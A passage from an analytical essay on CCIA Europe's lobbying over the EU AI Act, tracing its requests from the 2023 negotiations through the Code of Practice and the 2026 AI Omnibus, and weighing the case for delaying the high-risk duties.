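The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Genna criticised the definition of systemic risk as nearly circular and thought it gave the Commission too much discretion.

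The associations were right that computing power is not a measure of risk, since a smaller model may be more dangerous than a large one. But a provider can estimate computing power before training is finished, which makes it a practical way to decide which models to examine first.

| CCIA Europe's recommendation | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Duties only for high-risk uses | Rejected. All model providers have some duties, with partial exemptions for open-source models |
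| Exemption for providers who forbid high-risk uses | Rejected for models. The maker of an AI system who rules out high-risk changes need not hand over documentation to someone who makes them anyway |
| Documentation and help for deployers, and no Article 28b | Mostly accepted for ordinary models. Systemic-risk models have heavier duties, but the Act does not require independent experts |
| No new copyright duty | Rejected |
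| Whoever makes a general system high-risk becomes its provider | Accepted |
| Exemption for models already on the market | Rejected, but these models have until August 2027 |

CCIA Europe did better than its reaction suggested. In its release *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), Friedlaender said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and warned of "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy". De Champris said in the same release that the Act might chase away the European champions the EU wanted to support. In the unsigned text, CCIA Europe welcomed one change, the option for developers to show that a system is not high-risk.

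France and Germany remained unhappy with the deal, and some countries discussed reopening it, but national diplomats endorsed the final text on 2 February 2024. De Champris was milder this time in a statement from CCIA Europe (2024). He called the vote "an important step" but said that many rules were still unclear and that much would depend on how the EU implemented them.

### What the lobbying figures show

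Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry. The busiest month was March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. The Observatory named Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce as the most frequent visitors to Parliament, and gave no figure for CCIA.

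These numbers are good evidence of unequal access but much weaker evidence of influence, because they don't show what the lawmakers would have done otherwise. Parliament softened its plans after the March meetings, but members like Voss had opposed those plans before then.

Documents that the group obtained show that Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to the tiered approach. The paper was dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that approach, so the company evidently had inside information. Meta submitted 134 pages of suggested amendments, which few charities could match. Companies had also lobbied against a requirement to involve independent experts, which the final Act left out.

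Yet negotiators agreed on binding rules for foundation models the month after the report concluded that large companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing them. France had its own reason to resist such rules, because it hoped the start-up Mistral AI would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against Parliament's text. Governments probably listened more to companies like Mistral than to an association of mostly American firms, even though both wanted lighter rules.

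### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for models are brief, so much of the dispute moved to the Code of Practice, which fills in the detail until technical standards are ready. CCIA was involved from the start. *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (Kroet, 2024) reports that CCIA was one of ten associations that asked in August 2024 for more time to answer the Commission's consultation on general-purpose AI. The Commission had given them six weeks over the summer.

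The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk and has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft.

De Champris acknowledged in CCIA's statement that day that the drafters had made the safety chapter clearer, but he still found it "overly prescriptive", especially on external evaluations. The Code generally expects providers to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find qualified ones. The Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing, so de Champris had a point when he said the Code went beyond the law, though the usual objection to self-assessment applies here too.

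He thought the copyright chapter was worse than in the drafts. He objected to its complaint procedures, its requirements for search engines, and its vague process for developing new ways to opt out. Digital Watch's *Creative industries raise concerns over the EU AI Act* reported that creative organisations were also unhappy with the Code, but they wanted more protection for their work.

De Champris also complained that the Commission had still not published its guidelines on how the rules apply, with three weeks left before they took effect. This was a fair criticism, because the guidelines came out on 18 July, which gave companies about two weeks to read them.

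His claim that signing would leave companies worse off than not signing is less convincing. A company that stays out must still obey the Act and prove compliance some other way. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CCIA's members were therefore divided, with Amazon and Google accepting a text their association had called disproportionate.

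The Commission could not enforce the duties in their first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can now also complain to the Commission if they think its provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This gives small deployers some of the leverage they lack in contract negotiations.

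The Commission's capacity is limited, however. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, December 2026).

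## Pausing and simplifying the Act

In June 2025, nearly two years after Borggreen left, CCIA Europe asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. His successor, Daniel Friedlaender, and Boniface de Champris made the request. They and Alexandre Roure, the deputy head of office, then spoke for the association while the EU negotiated the AI Omnibus.

The industry asked for three different things, sometimes in the same press release:

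- a pause, so that duties don't apply until the missing guidance and standards exist, however long that takes
- a fixed delay, which moves the duties to a later date
- simplification, which removes or lightens duties for good

### The call for a pause

The campaign began with complaints about deadlines. Stieffatre's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU* reported that eight associations wrote to the Commission on 17 January 2025 about "significantly short deadlines". They also objected to a proposed law on AI liability and to the draft Code of Practice, which they said went beyond the Act. Neither that article nor the summary by Orgalim, an association of technology manufacturers, in *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the signatories, so whether CCIA Europe signed is unconfirmed. In May, CCIA Europe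 did sign a statement asking the Commission to give companies enough time to comply, published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers.

On 26 June, as heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA asked them to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". The rules for general-purpose models were the most urgent case, as they were due to apply on 2 August and still lacked guidance. Friedlaender said that Europe "cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake". De Champris wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify", but CCIA didn't name in its statement any duty it wanted removed.

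De Champris also spoke of the EU's "€3.4 trillion AI promise", which the unsigned text described as the Commission's projection of what AI would add to the EU economy by 2030. The figure probably comes from Amazon, a CCIA member. *Unlocking Europe’s AI Potential* (2024) presents research that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners. According to Amazon's *AI adoption forecast to unleash €600 billion growth in Europe’s economy*, the €3.4 trillion is the estimated impact of all technology adoption, and AI accounts for €600 billion of it, less than a fifth.

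The €3.4 trillion figure may have been attributed to the Commission because of an older forecast of €2.8 trillion, which Amazon's *Digital transformation can grow EU economy by 2.8 trillion euros* describes as the estimated benefit of reaching the Commission's digital targets for 2030. Even if the Commission did publish its own €3.4 trillion projection, the number would show what Europe could gain from the technology, not what it would lose if the Act applied on time.

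### The Commission's refusal

CCIA Europe had some support among governments. Agence Europe, reporting on CCIA's call for a pause, said the idea was gaining ground in Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany. Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters reported that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also asked for a pause. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told members of Parliament earlier in June that the Commission was implementing the Act, but she had also said that postponing parts of it should not be ruled out if the standards were late.

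On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause on some duties, Agence Europe reported in *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Unlike CCIA Europe's pause, this fixed delay would have given companies a date to plan for.

The Commission refused both the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier said the deadlines were in the law and the Commission had to enforce them. He was right that the Commission couldn't change them alone, but he also said that it doesn't write the standards and that he had no date for them. He was therefore defending the August 2026 deadline without knowing whether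 companies would have standards to follow by then.

In September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, again ruled out an "overall moratorium", Euronews reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The Commission kept to that position when it proposed a delay in November, which covered mainly the high-risk rules. The rules for general-purpose models had already started on schedule in August.

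### The Omnibus proposal

The Commission published the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the Omnibus tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Once the Commission decided this support was ready, providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring, would have six months to comply, and providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, would have 12. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

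The proposal also included some simplifications. For example, a provider would no longer have to register a system in an EU database if the system's use was on the high-risk list but the provider had judged the system not to be high-risk.

Roure called the package "a promising first step" in CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). In the same unsigned text, CCIA Europe complained that an early decision would leave companies only six to 12 months. It also regretted that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for models with systemic risk or changed copyright provisions that reach outside the EU. In CCIA Europe's *Don’t Let Digital Simplification Stall, EU Member States Warned by Tech Sector* (2025), Friedlaender asked for the delay to be in place "well before" August 2026.

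### The January 2026 position paper

CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), which has no named author, made eight requests. The first was to keep the two final dates and drop the mechanism that could bring them forward, because six months' notice was too short. Virkkunen seems to have thought so too, since a reporter at the July briefing said she had wanted companies to have a year after the standards were final.

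The second request concerned AI-generated content. From August 2026, providers would have to mark such content so that software can detect it, and deployers would have to label deepfakes. CCIA Europe had hosted a discussion of these rules in December, which it described in *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025). The Commission had offered six extra months, but only for the marking duty and only for systems already on the market. CCIA Europe wanted 12 months for both duties, including for new systems, because it expected the code of practice on labelling to arrive only shortly before the rules applied.

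CCIA Europe made three requests about enforcement. The Commission wanted its AI Office to supervise systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and to carry out any outside assessment those systems need before sale. CCIA Europe accepted the supervision but wanted providers to be able to choose another assessor. It also wanted national authorities to recognise each other's decisions, and regulators to have a formal mandate to promote innovation.

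The sixth request was to keep two of the Commission's changes. One replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments to encourage AI training. The other let companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in any AI system. The Act had allowed this only for high-risk systems. CCIA Europe's case for the second change was strong, because it is hard to tell whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

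CCIA Europe also proposed smaller amendments. It wanted to let companies use a data protection assessment in place of the Act's fundamental rights assessment, and meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It asked lawmakers to postpone the marking of AI-generated text until the technology works, and to exempt computer code. It also wanted providers to have more ways to show that a listed system is harmless.

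Finally, CCIA Europe asked that every company get the relief the Omnibus offered to smaller ones, such as simpler documentation. It argued that a system's risk depends on what it is and how people use it, not on the size of its provider. That is true, but the relief exists because compliance costs are a greater burden on small companies. If only risk mattered, lawmakers could just as well remove the relief for everyone.

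As negotiations continued, CCIA Europe concentrated on labelling. In March, de Champris called a 12-month grace period "crucial" in CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026). On 10 April, CCIA Europe and 14 other associations, including Europe's carmakers, repeated the request in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also asked negotiators to restore the registration exemption.

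### The May deal and the final law

The negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. In CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus*, de Champris was disappointed to see "so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". The unsigned text called the postponement of the high-risk rules "the bare minimum".

The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (A&O Shearman, 2026) describes the later changes to the text as mainly technical, so the criticism also applies to the final law. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

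| What CCIA Europe asked for | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Yes. 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 12 more months for marking and labelling, for new and existing systems | Mostly no. Four months, only for marking, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Choice of assessor | Partly. The AI Office stays responsible but must have accredited outside bodies do the work |
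| National authorities recognise each other's decisions | No |
| Innovation mandate for regulators | No |
| Keep the changes on staff training and bias | Bias yes, under strict conditions. Companies keep a softer training duty |
| Fewer overlaps with other laws | Partly. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count, and deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| Later marking of text, and none for code | No special treatment for either |
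| Small-company relief for all | No. It extends only to companies slightly above the small-business limit |
| No registration of listed systems judged not high-risk (joint statement, April 2026) | No. The duty stays, with a shorter form |
| Higher computing threshold for systemic risk (November 2025) | No |

CCIA Europe got its most important request, which concerned the high-risk duties, the most expensive part of the Act for most companies that have to meet them. Its complaint that companies would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August" with the marking and labelling rules was fair for new systems and for deployers, but providers of existing systems had until 2 December to mark their output.

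The registration duty is a small burden. A provider that considers its listed system harmless would have to write down its reasons even without the duty, and the new form no longer asks for a summary of those reasons or for the countries where the system is on sale. Without the register, authorities would have to find out which companies had exempted their own products. But the shorter form makes it harder for the public to see why a company thinks its system is harmless.

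The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, a measure the April statement had supported in principle, and gave the AI Office power to inspect the premises of companies it supervises.

### What the late standards justify

The industry's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies can't comply with the high-risk duties without technical standards.
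2. The standards are late.
3. The duties should therefore wait.

Nobody seriously disputes the second premise, and the amendment's own preamble accepts it.

The first premise is too strong, because standards are voluntary and a company can prove compliance in other ways. But proving compliance without standards costs more, and the proof is weaker because each company largely decides for itself what counts as a pass. That is still a good reason for a delay, particularly in a law that relies so much on companies checking themselves.

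The argument best fits the Commission's November proposal, which linked the duties to the standards. CCIA Europe had asked for such a link in June 2025 and opposed it seven months later. Its reason was sensible, since a company can't easily plan a product around a date the Commission might announce at six months' notice. But with fixed dates, if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will apply anyway and the industry will probably ask for another delay.

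For general-purpose models the argument lost most of its force within a month, when the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines came out.

Late standards don't justify removing a duty permanently. A company can fill in a registration form without a technical standard, and the computing threshold for models doesn't depend on one either. To justify these changes, CCIA Europe would have to show that the duties cost more than their protection is worth. The April statement called the registration burden "disproportionate" but gave no figure. CCIA Europe's case is stronger where two laws require the same work, because removing the duplicate saves money without reducing protection.

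### Objections to the delay

The most serious objection is that people go unprotected for longer. If a hiring program rejects an applicant in 2027, the applicant can't count on the provider having tested the program for bias as the Act requires. The usual reply is that discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but applicants rarely know enough about the program to use them.

The delay could also become a permanent exemption for some products. The high-risk rules don't cover systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, and so could new copies of it. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers' tools have no such deadline. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to products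 released over another 16 months. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption eventually, but it gives providers a reason to put off a redesign.

Critics of the Omnibus objected to more than the delay. The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack'* (2025) quoted the campaign group EDRi, which called the announcement "a massive reopening of the EU’s core digital protections". The announcement also covered privacy law, so the quote is weak evidence about the AI changes alone. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* reported that Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, saw American pressure behind the announcement.

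The employers' federation BusinessEurope replied in *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025) that European companies had long wanted such changes. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) also welcomed the longer deadlines. American firms were clearly not the only ones asking for these changes, but that doesn't settle whether the delay was good policy.

A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. The Commission's contractors estimated that one compliance employee costs €62,400 a year. At that rate, a small firm that hired one for August 2026 would spend about €83,000 over the extra 16 months, while a competitor that had done nothing could put off the expense. Some of the money would still be useful, because the firm will need most of the work later and can show it to cautious customers. But each postponement gives companies more reason to delay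 preparing in case there is another.

Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, so the industry has some influence over the delays it complains about. Their participation isn't evidence of stalling, and companies that want to sell high-risk systems have good reason to want clear standards. Still, a pause that lasts until the standards are finished would reward anyone who slowed them down. Fixed dates largely remove that incentive, provided companies believe the dates won't be postponed.

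### The Commission's defence in 2026

The Commission kept defending the Act while delaying parts of it. In April 2026 Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, told Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* that he "wouldn’t say that regulation is the enemy of innovation". He argued that guardrails build trust, and that companies in Europe have one AI law for 450 million people while those in America face rules that vary by state. A single law does make compliance easier, but the EU offered less certainty than Brunner suggested, because companies were less than four months from a deadline that lawmakers had not yet formally postponed.

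Virkkunen made a different case in September, in Axios' *EU tech chief*. She said the United States often ends up addressing the same concerns through court cases, and that Europe should also become "easier, simpler, faster" for business. The AI Act bans only a short list of practices, contrary to Elon Musk's complaint at the same summit that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". The European Commission's *What the EU does*, a page updated in August, still describes the aim as trustworthy AI that protects fundamental rights.

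CCIA Europe's latest known statement on the Act is its reaction to the May deal, and it is unclear whether the group asked for further changes in autumn 2026. Its next campaign on AI concerned competition. In *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, Peters (2026) presented a study that argued against extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, to generative AI. The study argued instead for ordinary competition law, under which authorities step in after a problem appears. CCIA had wanted a similar approach for high-risk AI in June 2020.
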